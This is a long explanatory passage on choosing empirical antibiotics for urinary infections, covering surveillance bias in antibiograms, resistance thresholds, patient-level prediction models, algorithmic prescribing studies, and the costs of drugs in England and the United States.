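A woman whose infection resists the first drug is more likely to go back to her doctor, who is then more likely to send a sample. Resistant infections are therefore over-represented among laboratory samples. Suppose 1,000 women have urinary infections, 15% of them resistant, and doctors send cultures for 10% of the susceptible infections and 40% of the resistant ones.

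| | Resistant | Susceptible | Total | Share resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All infections | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Cultured infections | 60 | 85 | 145 | 41% |

The laboratory reports a rate nearly three times the true one, even though it has made no mistake. Collecting more samples in the same way would not help, since the figure would still be 41% with 100,000 women.

The size of the error depends on how many times likelier doctors are to culture a resistant infection than a susceptible one. If that ratio is *k* and the true share of resistant infections is *r*:

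**Reported share** = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the example *k* is 4. If it were 2, the laboratory would report 26%, and if it were 1.3, about 19%.

To measure the error, researchers need to culture a sample from every patient with symptoms. Watts and colleagues asked four Manchester practices to do this for three months, and compared the results with those of routine samples from the whole city. Trimethoprim non-susceptibility was 5.2 percentage points lower in the four practices, which corresponds to a *k* of about 1.3. The interval was wide, from 15.1 points lower to 4.6 points higher, because the practices supplied only 110 *E. coli* isolates. Watts and colleagues concluded that routine data were good enough for setting prescribing policy.

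Earlier studies found larger gaps. Watts and colleagues cite an English study of women with symptoms of uncomplicated infection, in which routine data overestimated trimethoprim resistance by 10 to 13 points, and two German studies that found a gap of 10 or 11 points. The Manchester study could not separate simple infections from complicated ones, which may partly explain its smaller gap. *Prevalence of antimicrobial resistant Escherichia coli*, a Danish study, also describes simple infections as under-represented in surveillance data.

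The disagreement matters for trimethoprim in England, where the current resistance rate in samples from general practice is 27.9%. The Manchester correction would put the true rate at about 23%, and the larger correction would put it at 15 to 18%. The lower range seems the better guide for a healthy woman with a first infection, because it comes from studies of patients like her. Either way, trimethoprim resistance remains much more common than nitrofurantoin resistance.

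### Counting all the bacteria

The English rates cover only *E. coli*, but a doctor treating cystitis does not yet know which species is responsible. In the four Manchester practices, *E. coli* made up 67% of positive samples, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* 9%, and several other species the rest. A weighted antibiogram combines them into one figure for each drug:

**Expected coverage** = the sum, over all the bacteria, of (share of infections caused by the bacterium × share of that bacterium susceptible to the drug)

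Specialists call a table of such figures for one type of infection a weighted-incidence syndromic combination antibiogram, or WISCA. The example below uses the shares and the *E. coli* results from Manchester, but the susceptibilities of the other bacteria are invented.

| Bacterium | Share of infections | Susceptible to trimethoprim | Susceptible to nitrofurantoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 67% | 72% | 99% |
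| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 9% | 80% | 40% |
| All others | 24% | 60% | 70% |
| **Expected coverage** | | **70%** | **87%** |

For trimethoprim, the calculation is 0.67 × 0.72 + 0.09 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.70. Nitrofurantoin's lead shrinks from 27 points for *E. coli* alone to 17 overall. A doctor who looked only at *E. coli* would expect nitrofurantoin to work in 99% of patients.

Coverage depends on each species' share of infections as much as on its susceptibility. If *E. coli* caused 90% of infections, *Klebsiella* 3% and the others 7%, nitrofurantoin's coverage would be 95% and trimethoprim's 71%. Unusual species are more common in patients with catheters or repeated infections, so nitrofurantoin's coverage would probably be lower for them.

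The formula does not work for two drugs given together, because bacteria that resist one drug often resist another. To find the share of isolates that at least one of the drugs would stop, the laboratory has to check the results for each isolate and count.

### The 20% threshold for cystitis

Prescribers need a rule for using an antibiogram to choose a drug. The best-known rule for cystitis comes from IDSA's 2010 guideline, which recommended trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole only where no more than 20% of local bacteria resisted it. The threshold rested on expert opinion, informed by laboratory, clinical and modelling studies. England applied the same figure to trimethoprim. According to Watts and colleagues, guidelines came to prefer nitrofurantoin because resistance was above 20%.

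Average recovery time rises steadily with the local resistance rate, with no jump at 20%. In one of the British studies in NICE's evidence review, women whose bacteria resisted the drug took an average of 1.4 days longer to recover. If 20% of infections are resistant, resistance therefore adds 0.28 days, or about seven hours, to the average recovery. At 29% it adds about ten hours, and at 2% less than one. A panel could have defended a threshold of 15% or 25% almost as well.

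The threshold also doesn't account for resistance to the alternative drug. Nitrofurantoin, with about 2% resistance, would be the better choice for most women even if trimethoprim resistance were 15%. The threshold matters more for a patient who cannot take nitrofurantoin, such as the 82-year-old woman with weak kidneys. In routine samples from Manchester women aged 65 and over, non-susceptibility was 34% for trimethoprim and 17% for cefalexin. Her doctor could not tell from the rule "avoid trimethoprim above 20%" alone which drug to use instead, or whether it would be any better.

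Bias in routine data pushes the resistance figure up, and Watts and colleagues suggest that an area may therefore cross the threshold too early. Doctors might then switch to broader antibiotics sooner than necessary, which could increase resistance to those drugs.

### The thresholds for sepsis

The 2025 US guideline also sets thresholds, but only for patients with sepsis from a complicated infection. Trautner and colleagues suggest a drug to which at least 80% of the relevant bacteria are susceptible, or at least 90% if the patient is in septic shock. The relevant bacteria are the species found in the patient's last urine culture or, if there is no earlier culture, *E. coli*. Patients in septic shock still need drugs to keep their blood pressure up after receiving fluids, and they have high lactate in the blood.

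The panel judged that a first drug that turns out not to work should cause no more than one extra death per 100 patients treated. It combined that limit with its estimate that the odds of death are 1.56 times as high when the first drug fails. A simple calculation, with the minimum death rates that the guideline gives for sepsis (10%) and septic shock (40%), comes close to the panel's thresholds:

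| | Sepsis without shock | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the first drug works | 10% | 40% |
| Deaths if it does not (odds × 1.56) | 14.8% | 51.0% |
| Extra deaths per 100 patients on a drug that fails | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| Share of resistant bacteria that adds one death per 100 patients | 21% | 9% |
| Susceptibility needed | 79% | 91% |

For sepsis without shock, a death rate of 10% is odds of 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.56 gives 0.173, a death rate of 14.8%. If 21% of patients have resistant bacteria, the extra deaths are 21% of 4.8 percentage points, or about one per 100 patients.

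The thresholds are sensitive to both the odds ratio and the tolerated number of deaths. With an odds ratio of 2.46, the upper end of the panel's interval, the same calculation gives susceptibility thresholds of 91% for sepsis and 95% or more for shock. With 0.99, the lower end, there are no extra deaths and no reason for a threshold. Halving the tolerated number of deaths would raise the thresholds to about 90% and 95%. Trautner and colleagues acknowledge that the panel chose one death in 100 by consensus, without research on what patients or clinicians would accept, and that nobody has tested the thresholds in practice.

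For patients without sepsis, whose death rate is 5% or less, the calculation gives a threshold of about 61%. But a drug that works in only six patients out of ten would be a poor choice for other reasons, such as slower recovery. The panel could not model these because studies defined treatment failure too differently.

A small hospital may have too few isolates to apply the thresholds. If 80% of 30 isolates are susceptible, the true rate could be well below the threshold for sepsis or high enough to meet the one for shock.

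### The case against using an antibiogram for one patient

Trautner and colleagues made the antibiogram the last of their four steps because the evidence that it improves outcomes for individual patients is very uncertain. A doctor also seldom knows which species to look up, or how the hospital compiled the antibiogram. The figures may not apply to someone who has recently lived in another state, travelled abroad or spent weeks in hospital, because that person may carry bacteria that are rare locally.

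The panel cites a study of American veterans' hospitals by Hasegawa, Church and colleagues (2023), *Diagnostic accuracy of antibiograms in predicting the risk of antimicrobial resistance*. They built antibiograms for 127 hospitals from about 1.5 million *E. coli* isolates and tested how well each year's antibiogram predicted resistance in the next year's patients. They included only patients with no *E. coli* culture in the previous 12 months, for whom doctors have the least other information.

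Hasegawa and colleagues measured how well hospital antibiograms predicted resistance, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen resistant isolate came from a hospital with a worse figure than a randomly chosen susceptible one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The antibiograms scored 0.686 for ceftriaxone, 0.637 for fluoroquinolones and 0.578 for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers suggested that guidelines that promote antibiograms for choosing a first drug may need to be reconsidered.

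These scores show that an antibiogram cannot pick out the patients with resistant bacteria, but its percentages can be correct. Suppose that one hospital has 10% resistance to a drug, another has 30%, both treat the same number of patients, and both antibiograms are exactly accurate. The area under the curve is only 0.66, because every patient in a hospital gets the same percentage. The tables are still useful, because the drug would meet the 20% rule in the first hospital and fail it in the second.

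### Local data in area guidelines

An accurate average is enough for a committee that writes an area's prescribing guide, because it chooses a default for thousands of people rather than a drug for one patient. If 28% of infections resist one drug and 2% resist another, then among 1,000 infected women, about 260 more will have an infection resistant to the first drug than to the second, whichever women they are. Even if the true rate for the first drug is 15%, the difference is 130.

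A committee can also do work that a doctor has no time for, such as checking how the laboratory handled repeat samples, allowing for the bias towards failed treatments, combining figures from small practices, and weighing resistance against side effects and price. IDSA's 2016 advice on antibiotic stewardship recommended separate antibiograms by ward or age group to shape a hospital's general recommendations. *Variation in facility-level likelihood of drug-resistant Staphylococcus aureus in outpatients*, a study of a different bacterium, similarly describes antibiograms in its introduction as questionable for prediction but useful for tracking resistance at a finer scale than whole states.

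The argument for area guidelines rests mostly on calculations from resistance figures. Trautner and colleagues call for a randomised trial in which some doctors choose a first drug with an antibiogram and others without one. A trial of area guidelines would be harder, because whole areas would have to follow different advice. For cystitis, the calculations are convincing because the gap in resistance between nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim is so large. They are much less convincing when two drugs differ by five percentage points, since sampling differences alone can produce a gap that large.

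Local resistance rates also affect how a doctor should interpret a patient's history. A patient who has not recently taken a fluoroquinolone is usually at lower risk of resistance to that class. But Trautner and colleagues warn that where more than 45% of local *E. coli* resist fluoroquinolones, not having taken one recently is no evidence that the drug will work.

A system that answers the question about urinary infections should therefore take its default drug from the area guideline and give the local rate as the reason. For an English general practice with no more local data, it could add: "*E. coli* in GP urine samples, England, July–September 2026: 27.9% resistant to trimethoprim, 1.8% to nitrofurantoin. Rates in first infections are probably lower." If it gave only "28% resistant", the doctor couldn't tell whether the figure came from urine or blood, general practice or hospital, this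 year or 2018.

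## Predicting resistance from a patient's own record

A woman with her fourth urinary infection this year probably has a much higher risk of trimethoprim resistance than a woman with her first, but an area resistance rate doesn't distinguish between them. A resistant strain can stay in the gut for months after symptoms have gone, and each course of antibiotics kills susceptible gut bacteria, leaving more room for resistant ones. Staying in a hospital or care home also exposes patients to other people's bacteria.

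### What an earlier culture is worth

MacFadden, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *The Predictive Utility of Prior Positive Urine Cultures*, compared 22,019 pairs of positive cultures from 4,351 patients in Toronto and Chicago. The later bacteria were at least as susceptible as the earlier ones in 83% of pairs four to eight weeks apart and in 75% of pairs more than 32 weeks apart.

For the 2025 US guideline, Trautner and colleagues reviewed this study and three others. The table gives the median results for cultures from the previous 12 months.

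| Drug or class | If the earlier bacteria were resistant, chance of resistance now | If the earlier bacteria were susceptible, chance of susceptibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | 76% | 95% |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 59% | 86% |
| Third-generation cephalosporins, such as ceftriaxone | 56% | 72% |
| Carbapenems | 48% | 98% |

An earlier resistant result changes the decision more than an earlier susceptible one, although the panel concluded that the susceptible result was the better predictor. Susceptible results do predict the next culture correctly more often, but most bacteria are susceptible to begin with. If 20% of a clinic's patients have bacteria that resist trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an earlier susceptible culture lowers a patient's risk from 20% to about 14%, while an earlier resistant one raises it to about 59%. A susceptible result is more useful where resistance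 is common. In the hospitals that MacFadden and colleagues studied, 40% of urine isolates resisted ciprofloxacin, but under 20% did among patients whose earlier bacteria had been susceptible and who had taken no fluoroquinolone since.

An earlier culture predicts resistance less well if it is old, if a negative culture came after it, or if the patient has taken antibiotics in the meantime. Many patients have no earlier culture; in two of the US studies the panel used, only 20 to 30% had one. The panel found no direct evidence on whether choosing antibiotics based on earlier cultures improves patients' recovery.

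### How the risk fades

The largest study of this fading is *Personal clinical history predicts antibiotic resistance of urinary tract infections* (Yelin, Snitser and colleagues, 2019). It used ten years of records from Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli health organisation with about two million members. The data covered 711,099 positive urine samples from 315,047 patients, and more than five million antibiotic purchases.

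For each pair of samples from one patient, they calculated a risk ratio: the chance that the second sample was resistant if the first was resistant, divided by the chance if the first was susceptible. It fell with time along a simple curve:

**Risk ratio after *t* weeks** = *M* × e^(−*t*/*τ*) + *P*

*M* is the part of the ratio that fades, *τ* is how slowly it fades, and *P* is a constant part that remains for years. With invented values of *M* = 6, *τ* = 30 weeks and *P* = 2, the ratio starts at 8 and falls to 4.5 after six months, 3.1 after a year and 2.2 after two years. In the real data, the ratio reached about 8 at short intervals for some drugs and was usually still above 3 after half a year. *τ* was more than six months for most drugs and more than a year for ciprofloxacin, so a rule that ignores cultures older than three months would discard useful information.

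The constant part always stayed above 1, the value at which an earlier result makes no difference. Some patients seem to have a lasting tendency to resistant infections, perhaps because the same strain keeps returning or because of something else about them that the records do not show.

### Recent antibiotics and hospital stays

Past purchases of a drug also predicted resistance to it. In the Israeli data, buying ciprofloxacin raised the odds of a ciprofloxacin-resistant infection by a factor of 1.5 after half a year and 1.2 after two years. Ciprofloxacin purchases also predicted resistance to unrelated drugs, but Yelin and colleagues found that most of this effect disappeared once they adjusted for the other resistances in the same sample. Ciprofloxacin selects for bacteria that resist it, and those bacteria often resist other drugs too.

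Trautner and colleagues give a much larger figure for fluoroquinolones, a pooled odds ratio of 13.7 (8.4 to 22.4) for resistance in patients who had taken one before. That is probably too high, because the most precise study found only 1.95 (1.66 to 2.28), while the most extreme found 30 (6 to 158). Earlier use of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole multiplied the odds of resistance to it by about 2.5.

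The estimates ranged from no effect to about four times the odds of fluoroquinolone resistance for recent hospital stays, and from about two to four times the odds for nursing home residents. The panel considered these factors too weak, and too closely linked to antibiotic use, to guide the choice of drug. A statistical model can combine several weak predictors that a doctor could do little with.

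### How a prediction model is built

A model that predicts resistance for each drug takes about five steps to build:

1. **Gather the inputs.** These usually include age, sex, earlier cultures, recent antibiotics, other illnesses and hospital stays. Some models also include the recent resistance rate where the patient was seen.
2. **Attach the outcome.** For each past infection, the outcome is the laboratory's result for each drug. Because the laboratory tests several drugs on the same bacteria, researchers know whether a drug that the patient never took would have matched the infection. Few other areas of medicine have this advantage.
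3. **Fit a model for each drug.** Logistic regression, the simplest method, multiplies the odds of resistance by a factor for each input.
4. **Test it on later patients.** Researchers train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones, as they would have to in real use.
5. **Add a rule.** The rule turns the list of probabilities into one recommended drug.

In a rough example of the third step, a patient whose risk of resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would otherwise be 20% has odds of 0.25. An earlier resistant culture multiplies the odds by 4.7, a figure at the lower end of the guideline's range, which raises the risk to 54%. A recent course of the drug multiplies the odds by another 2.5, which raises the risk to 75%. A fitted model would estimate these factors together from one set of patients.

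The Israeli models scored from 0.70 for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid (co-amoxiclav) to 0.83 for ciprofloxacin. In the study of American veterans, hospital antibiograms scored 0.58 to 0.69 on the same scale. The comparison is approximate because the veterans' study left out patients with a recent *E. coli* culture, whose resistance is easiest to predict.

### The Israeli test against doctors

Yelin and colleagues then examined 11,952 infections from the final year in patients who had bought an antibiotic on the day of their urine test. The bacteria were resistant to the prescribed drug in 8.5% of cases. If the same prescriptions had been randomly distributed among these patients, the figure would have been 9.4%, so the doctors' knowledge of each patient helped only a little.

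The simplest rule, which picks the drug with the lowest predicted resistance, reduced the figure to 5.1%. But it almost never chose trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or cefalexin, and it favoured low-resistance drugs such as ciprofloxacin, which doctors often hold back. A second rule, which used each drug exactly as often as the doctors had and changed only who received it, reduced the figure to 5.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the same drugs to different patients.

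### Weighing coverage against broad-spectrum use

A rule has to put a number on the trade-off between covering one patient's infection with a broad-spectrum drug and slowing resistance for everyone else. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

**Score** = *w* × probability that the bacteria are susceptible + (1 − *w*) × (1 for a first-line drug, 0 for a broad-spectrum one)

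The software recommends the drug with the highest score. Suppose a model gives a woman with cystitis these probabilities:

| Drug | Chance that the bacteria are susceptible | Score with *w* = 0.8 | Score with *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin (first-line) | 80% | **0.84** | 0.82 |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (first-line) | 70% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ciprofloxacin (broad-spectrum) | 95% | 0.76 | **0.86** |

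For the same patient and the same predictions, the recommendation changes from nitrofurantoin to ciprofloxacin when *w* rises above 0.87. The broad-spectrum drug is recommended if its chance of working exceeds the other drug's by more than (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*. This threshold is 25 percentage points when *w* is 0.8 and 11 points when it is 0.9. A committee that sets *w* at 0.9 accepts one extra ineffective prescription to avoid nine broad-spectrum ones. Data can't settle whether that trade-off is right, because a failed drug harms the patient, while avoiding broad-spectrum drugs mostly benefits other people. The right trade-off also differs between cystitis and sepsis.

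### The Boston studies

Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*, tested this approach on women with uncomplicated infections. Their algorithm aimed to choose the narrowest-spectrum drug likely to work. In 3,629 patients from 2014 to 2016, it chose second-line drugs 67% less often than the doctors had, and drugs that the bacteria resisted 18% less often.

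In 1,157 cases the doctor had chosen a second-line drug and the algorithm chose a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked against the infection in 1,066 of them. The other 91 patients would have received a drug that the bacteria resisted, although the doctor's choice would have failed for some of them too. When a doctor had chosen a first-line drug that the bacteria resisted, the algorithm found a working first-line drug in 183 of 392 cases.

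The Boston records, now known as the AMR-UTI dataset, come from Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital. Boominathan and colleagues, from the same group, compared different weights using 15,806 samples from 13,682 women. Their second-line drugs were the fluoroquinolones ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin. The last row of the table is based on the resistance rate in the same test samples.

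| How the drug is chosen | Bacteria resist the drug | Patient receives a fluoroquinolone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 2014–16 | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Algorithm, weighted towards coverage | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Algorithm, weighted towards sparing fluoroquinolones | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

The algorithm did better than the doctors on both measures, but so would a rule that gave every woman nitrofurantoin. When fluoroquinolones are almost ruled out, the model's use of each patient's record reduces mismatches by 0.2 percentage points compared with that rule. Weighting the model towards coverage prevents two more mismatches per 100 women than the rule does, but requires 28 courses of a fluoroquinolone. Some women cannot take nitrofurantoin, and the model is more useful for them. The record matters most in choosing between two drugs when resistance to both is substantial.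 When the Boston model chose nitrofurantoin over trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the strongest factors were earlier resistance to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and a recent course of it, while area-wide resistance rates counted for less.

Boominathan and colleagues also had the algorithm leave some cases to doctors. When it left them 45% of cases, its mismatch rate in the rest was 2.0 percentage points lower than the doctors', and when it left them 85%, the difference was 3.1 points. Doctors might find it easier to accept software that interrupts them for only one patient in seven, and it would still catch many of the worst choices.

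### Using prescribers' own judgement

A single weight covers only one trade-off, but doctors also care about side effects and whether the patient can swallow tablets. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, asked 49 British clinicians to rank 13 hypothetical antibiotics by their characteristics, and used the rankings to estimate how much each characteristic mattered. Acting specifically on urinary infections raised a drug's ranking the most, toxicity lowered it the most, and cost had little effect.

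Their algorithm combines these weights with predictions from American hospital records for 13 real drugs:

**Value of a drug** = chance that the bacteria are susceptible × (score for avoiding side effects + score for the drug's characteristics + severity score)

The severity score multiplies the weight of drugs that can be given intravenously by 1 for the least ill patients and by about 20 for the most ill. In a very sick patient, that term outweighs the others, so the algorithm picks the intravenous drug most likely to work.

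Howard and colleagues compared the algorithm's choices with what doctors had given 336 emergency patients in Boston. The algorithm's drug matched the bacteria in 83.6% of cases and the doctors' in 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger for matching drugs from the World Health Organization's Access group, which the WHO wants doctors to use first because they are less likely to drive resistance. The algorithm chose one in 75.6% of cases and the doctors in 11.9%.

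That comparison is unfair to the doctors. A third of the patients had no recorded symptoms that suggested a urinary infection, and nearly half had no diagnosis of one. Doctors often gave the sickest patients piperacillin-tazobactam with vancomycin, which suggests that they were treating several possible infections at once, whereas the simulation assumed that the urine was the source of infection. The simulation also did not account for whether the infection had reached the kidneys, so it could count nitrofurantoin as a success in a patient it would not cure.

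The top-ranked drug also depended on which specialists set the weights. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value with the weights of most specialties, but gentamicin, which is usually injected, ranked highest with those of intensive care doctors or surgeons. Only five of the 49 clinicians were general practitioners, who treat most cystitis.

### What past records cannot show

No patient in these studies took the drug the algorithm chose. The researchers measured laboratory mismatches, and a patient can recover despite a mismatch or stay ill without one. The average benefit for cystitis is also small. If a resistant infection lasts 1.4 days longer, as in one of the British studies, reducing mismatches from 8.5% to 5.9% shortens the average illness by less than an hour. Nearly all of that benefit goes to the 26 women in every 1,000 who avoid a mismatch. A better first drug could matter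 much more in a kidney infection or sepsis.

Like antibiograms, the models are based only on cultured infections, so they probably overestimate the risk of resistance for a woman with a first infection. A rule that uses these predictions may move her to a broad-spectrum drug unnecessarily. She also has no earlier cultures, so her predicted risk will be close to the average for her age and area.

Prediction models can become less accurate over time, and comparisons with doctors can become outdated as prescribing changes. In Boston, nitrofurantoin's share of prescriptions rose from 15.9% in 2007–13 to 34.5% in 2014–16. If doctors have continued to move away from fluoroquinolones, the algorithm would prevent fewer fluoroquinolone prescriptions today. Howard and colleagues tested their models across different periods, and the one for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics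 can trigger, scored 0.89 with one pair of training and test periods and only 0.61 with another.

A model may also fail in another hospital. Only 6.4% of the Boston women's later samples resisted ciprofloxacin, but *Using machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance to support optimal empiric treatment* (Brintz, Nevers and colleagues, 2022) reports that close to 30% of *E. coli* from American veterans resisted fluoroquinolones. A model trained on the Boston data would start from much too low a risk in a veterans' clinic. *Development of Predictive Models to Inform a Novel Risk Categorization Framework* lists race and US census region as important predictors. Census region doesn't apply outside the United States, and race probably stands in for differences in care and exposure that vary from place to place. That paper recommends testing the models in other countries and adjusting them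 to local resistance rates.

### Use in clinics

The best evidence from real use comes from UTI Smart-Set, a tool that combines predicted resistance with guidelines. *AI driven decision support reduces antibiotic mismatches and inappropriate use* (Shapiro Ben David, Romano and colleagues, 2025) studied its effect on prescribing in a large outpatient organisation. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, when doctors followed the tool, 8.9% of prescriptions were mismatches and 6.4% were for ciprofloxacin, compared with 14.2% and 32.9% when they did not.

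These differences probably overstate the tool's effect, because doctors chose when to follow it and may have overruled it for the patients with the most difficult histories, whose infections were more likely to be resistant anyway. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for UTI* (Gohil, 2024) tested a related approach in a randomised trial in hospitals and found that prompts for patients at low risk of resistant bacteria reduced broad-spectrum prescribing. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, a 2026 review, found that studies of the prediction models themselves had not established a benefit to patients.

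A question-answering system with no access to records can still use the strongest of these findings. After naming trimethoprim, it could add: "Check her last urine culture, even if it is a year old, and avoid trimethoprim if the bacteria were resistant."

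## Price and availability

A patient may be unable to get a drug that is very likely to work because the pharmacy has run out, the insurer refuses to pay, or the price is too high. A health service or insurer usually pays most of the purchase price, and the patient pays the rest. If the drug fails, someone also has to pay for another appointment and another course. If it encourages resistance, future patients' infections become harder to treat.

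### What a course costs in England

The Drug Tariff, a price list for England and Wales, sets what the NHS pays pharmacies for the drugs they dispense. It sets pharmacists' fees for their services separately, as a UK government consultation explains. The table uses July 2026 prices from the NHS Business Services Authority's *Basic Prices of Drugs* (2026) for NICE's three-day courses and its single dose of fosfomycin. Each of the two nitrofurantoin prices is a share of the price of a larger pack.

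| Drug and form | Course for a non-pregnant woman | Price, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin 50 mg, ordinary capsules | 12 capsules, one four times a day | £0.64 |
| Trimethoprim 200 mg | 6 tablets, one twice a day | £1.27 |
| Nitrofurantoin 100 mg, modified-release | 6 capsules, one twice a day | £3.43 |
| Fosfomycin 3 g | 1 sachet | £5.02 |
| Pivmecillinam 200 mg | 10 tablets, two at first, then one three times a day | £5.40 |

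These differences are too small to decide what one woman should take, but they add up for the NHS. If all seven million yearly prescriptions for lower UTIs were three-day courses, choosing modified-release nitrofurantoin over trimethoprim every time would cost about £15 million more.

The form of nitrofurantoin affects the price of treatment more than the choice between nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim does. Modified-release capsules cost about five times as much as ordinary ones, but for the extra £2.79 the patient takes two fewer doses a day. Liquids for children cost far more. The 18 kg five-year-old in the earlier dosing example needs about 43 ml of trimethoprim liquid, and a 100 ml bottle costs £16.22. She would need about 32 ml of nitrofurantoin liquid, but it comes in a 300 ml bottle that costs £246.57, nearly 200 times as much as a woman's course of trimethoprim tablets. A doctor needs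 to know the prices of the children's liquids to follow NICE's advice to give a child the cheaper of two equally suitable drugs.

Every price should be given with its date. All the drugs in the table except pivmecillinam, whose Tariff price is tied to the brand Selexid, belong to Category M, a group of generics whose prices the government adjusts each quarter. According to NHSBSA (2026), the changes from April 2026 reflected market movements between October and December 2025, so even a current Tariff price lags behind the market.

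Patients in England pay the same flat charge for each prescription item, or nothing if they are exempt, whichever drug the doctor chooses.

### American prices and the new drugs

In the United States, patients may have to pay for the drug themselves, and prices vary much more than in England. The Medical Letter's *Gepotidacin (Blujepa)* (2026), from an American bulletin that reviews drugs, lists trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, nitrofurantoin, fosfomycin and pivmecillinam as the preferred first drugs for uncomplicated infections in non-pregnant women. The first two are old generics and usually cheap, and fosfomycin generally costs more than either. A three-day course of nine pivmecillinam tablets costs about $940, more than a hundred times its English price.

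European doctors have used pivmecillinam for over 40 years, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it until 2024. It had only recently become available in the US when The Medical Letter (2026) reviewed it in April 2026.

Gepotidacin belongs to a new class of antibiotics. It blocks two enzymes that bacteria need to copy their DNA. Fluoroquinolones block the same enzymes but bind to them differently, and gepotidacin has stopped some fluoroquinolone-resistant *E. coli* in the laboratory. The FDA approved it on 25 March 2025 for women and girls aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kg, according to Epocrates' *Novel antibacterial approved for uncomplicated UTI in females* (2025). In December 2025, a five-day course of 20 tablets had a list price of $1,900, or $95 a tablet. This is the price the manufacturer publishes for wholesalers, and an insurer may pay less.

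The Medical Letter calls gepotidacin "very expensive" and advises doctors to reserve it for patients without other options. Other reasons for this advice are that the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, that it interacts with many other medicines, and that 16% of patients in its main trials had diarrhoea.

Sulopenem, sold as Orlynvah, is related to the carbapenems, which hospitals rely on for resistant infections. Each tablet also contains probenecid, which slows the kidneys' removal of some drugs. The FDA approved Orlynvah for women who have few or no other oral options, but not for complicated infections. The Medical Letter recommends against using it as empirical treatment for cystitis.

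According to Urology Times (2025), sulopenem was approved in October 2024 but did not go on sale until August 2025. For about ten months, software that treated approved drugs as available would have suggested a drug that no American pharmacy could supply. It would have made the same mistake with pivmecillinam for longer.

### Approved lists

Most hospitals and insurers keep a formulary, a list of the drugs they will stock or pay for, and attach conditions to the expensive ones. The State of Minnesota's *Blujepa* (2026) gives the August 2026 conditions for gepotidacin in the state's public insurance programme. The patient's age and weight must match an accepted use of the drug, and the infection must be caused by a susceptible strain of at least one of five named bacteria.

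Read literally, the last condition requires a laboratory result. A culture takes one to three days, so a doctor who wants to treat a woman's urinary infection today would have to start with something else, even though gepotidacin could be a medically reasonable choice.

Minnesota also sets conditions for covering sulopenem. It excludes patients with a history of certain blood disorders or of allergy to penicillin-like drugs, and those taking the painkiller ketorolac. It pays for ten tablets per course, with no renewal. Some of these conditions repeat safety checks that the prescriber should make anyway, so a system that already checks allergies and other medicines could also show the doctor whether the insurer is likely to approve the drug.

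### Expected cost

A cheap drug that often fails can cost more overall than a dearer one that usually works. The simplest way to compare them is:

**Expected cost** = price + chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose one drug costs 1 and fails 20% of the time, another costs 5 and fails 8% of the time, and each failure costs 40 for another appointment and another drug.

- Cheaper drug: 1 + 0.20 × 40 = 9
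- Dearer drug: 5 + 0.08 × 40 = 8.2

The more expensive drug costs less overall as long as a failure costs more than about 33. That threshold is the difference in price divided by the difference in failure rates, here 4 ÷ 0.12. The cost of a failure is usually the least certain of the three numbers.

In England, modified-release nitrofurantoin costs £2.16 more than trimethoprim, but resistance in *E. coli* is about 26 percentage points lower for nitrofurantoin. If every resistant infection led to a second consultation, nitrofurantoin would save money whenever that consultation and the second drug together cost more than about £8. If only half did, the threshold would be about £17. A doctor's appointment alone probably costs more than £17, so nitrofurantoin is likely to be cheaper overall.

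In England, whether nitrofurantoin costs less than fosfomycin depends on the type of capsule. In SCOUT, the Spanish trial, the share of women free of symptoms at a week was 15.5 percentage points higher with five days of nitrofurantoin than with one dose of fosfomycin. At July 2026 prices, the fifteen 100 mg doses of nitrofurantoin would cost £1.60 as ordinary 50 mg capsules, while the fosfomycin sachet costs £5.02. On those figures nitrofurantoin is both cheaper and more effective, so comparing the two doesn't require an estimate of what a treatment failure costs. As modified-release capsules, the same doses would cost £8.58. The NHS would then pay £3.56 more per woman than for fosfomycin, or about £23 (£3.56 ÷ 0.155) for each additional woman free of symptoms at a week.

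Gepotidacin fares much worse. Citeline's *GSK's Blujepa Brings Innovation To The Antibiotic Space* gives the success rates from EAGLE-2 and EAGLE-3, two trials that compared it with nitrofurantoin.

| Trial | Gepotidacin | Nitrofurantoin | Extra cost per additional success, if nitrofurantoin were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-2 | 50.6% | 47% | about $53,000 |
| EAGLE-3 | 58.5% | 43.6% | about $12,750 |

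EAGLE-2 showed only that gepotidacin was no worse than nitrofurantoin, so the first figure could be far higher or lower. The second figure means that a failure would have to cost nearly $13,000 before gepotidacin paid for itself, and few failures of cystitis treatment cost that much. The trials also counted treatment as a success only if the symptoms had gone and the bacteria had cleared, so some of the "failures" may have been women who felt well and needed no further treatment.

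If a woman's bacteria resist every older tablet, nitrofurantoin would do little for her, and she might otherwise need days of injections or a hospital stay. The drug may then be worth $1,900, which is the reason for keeping it in reserve.

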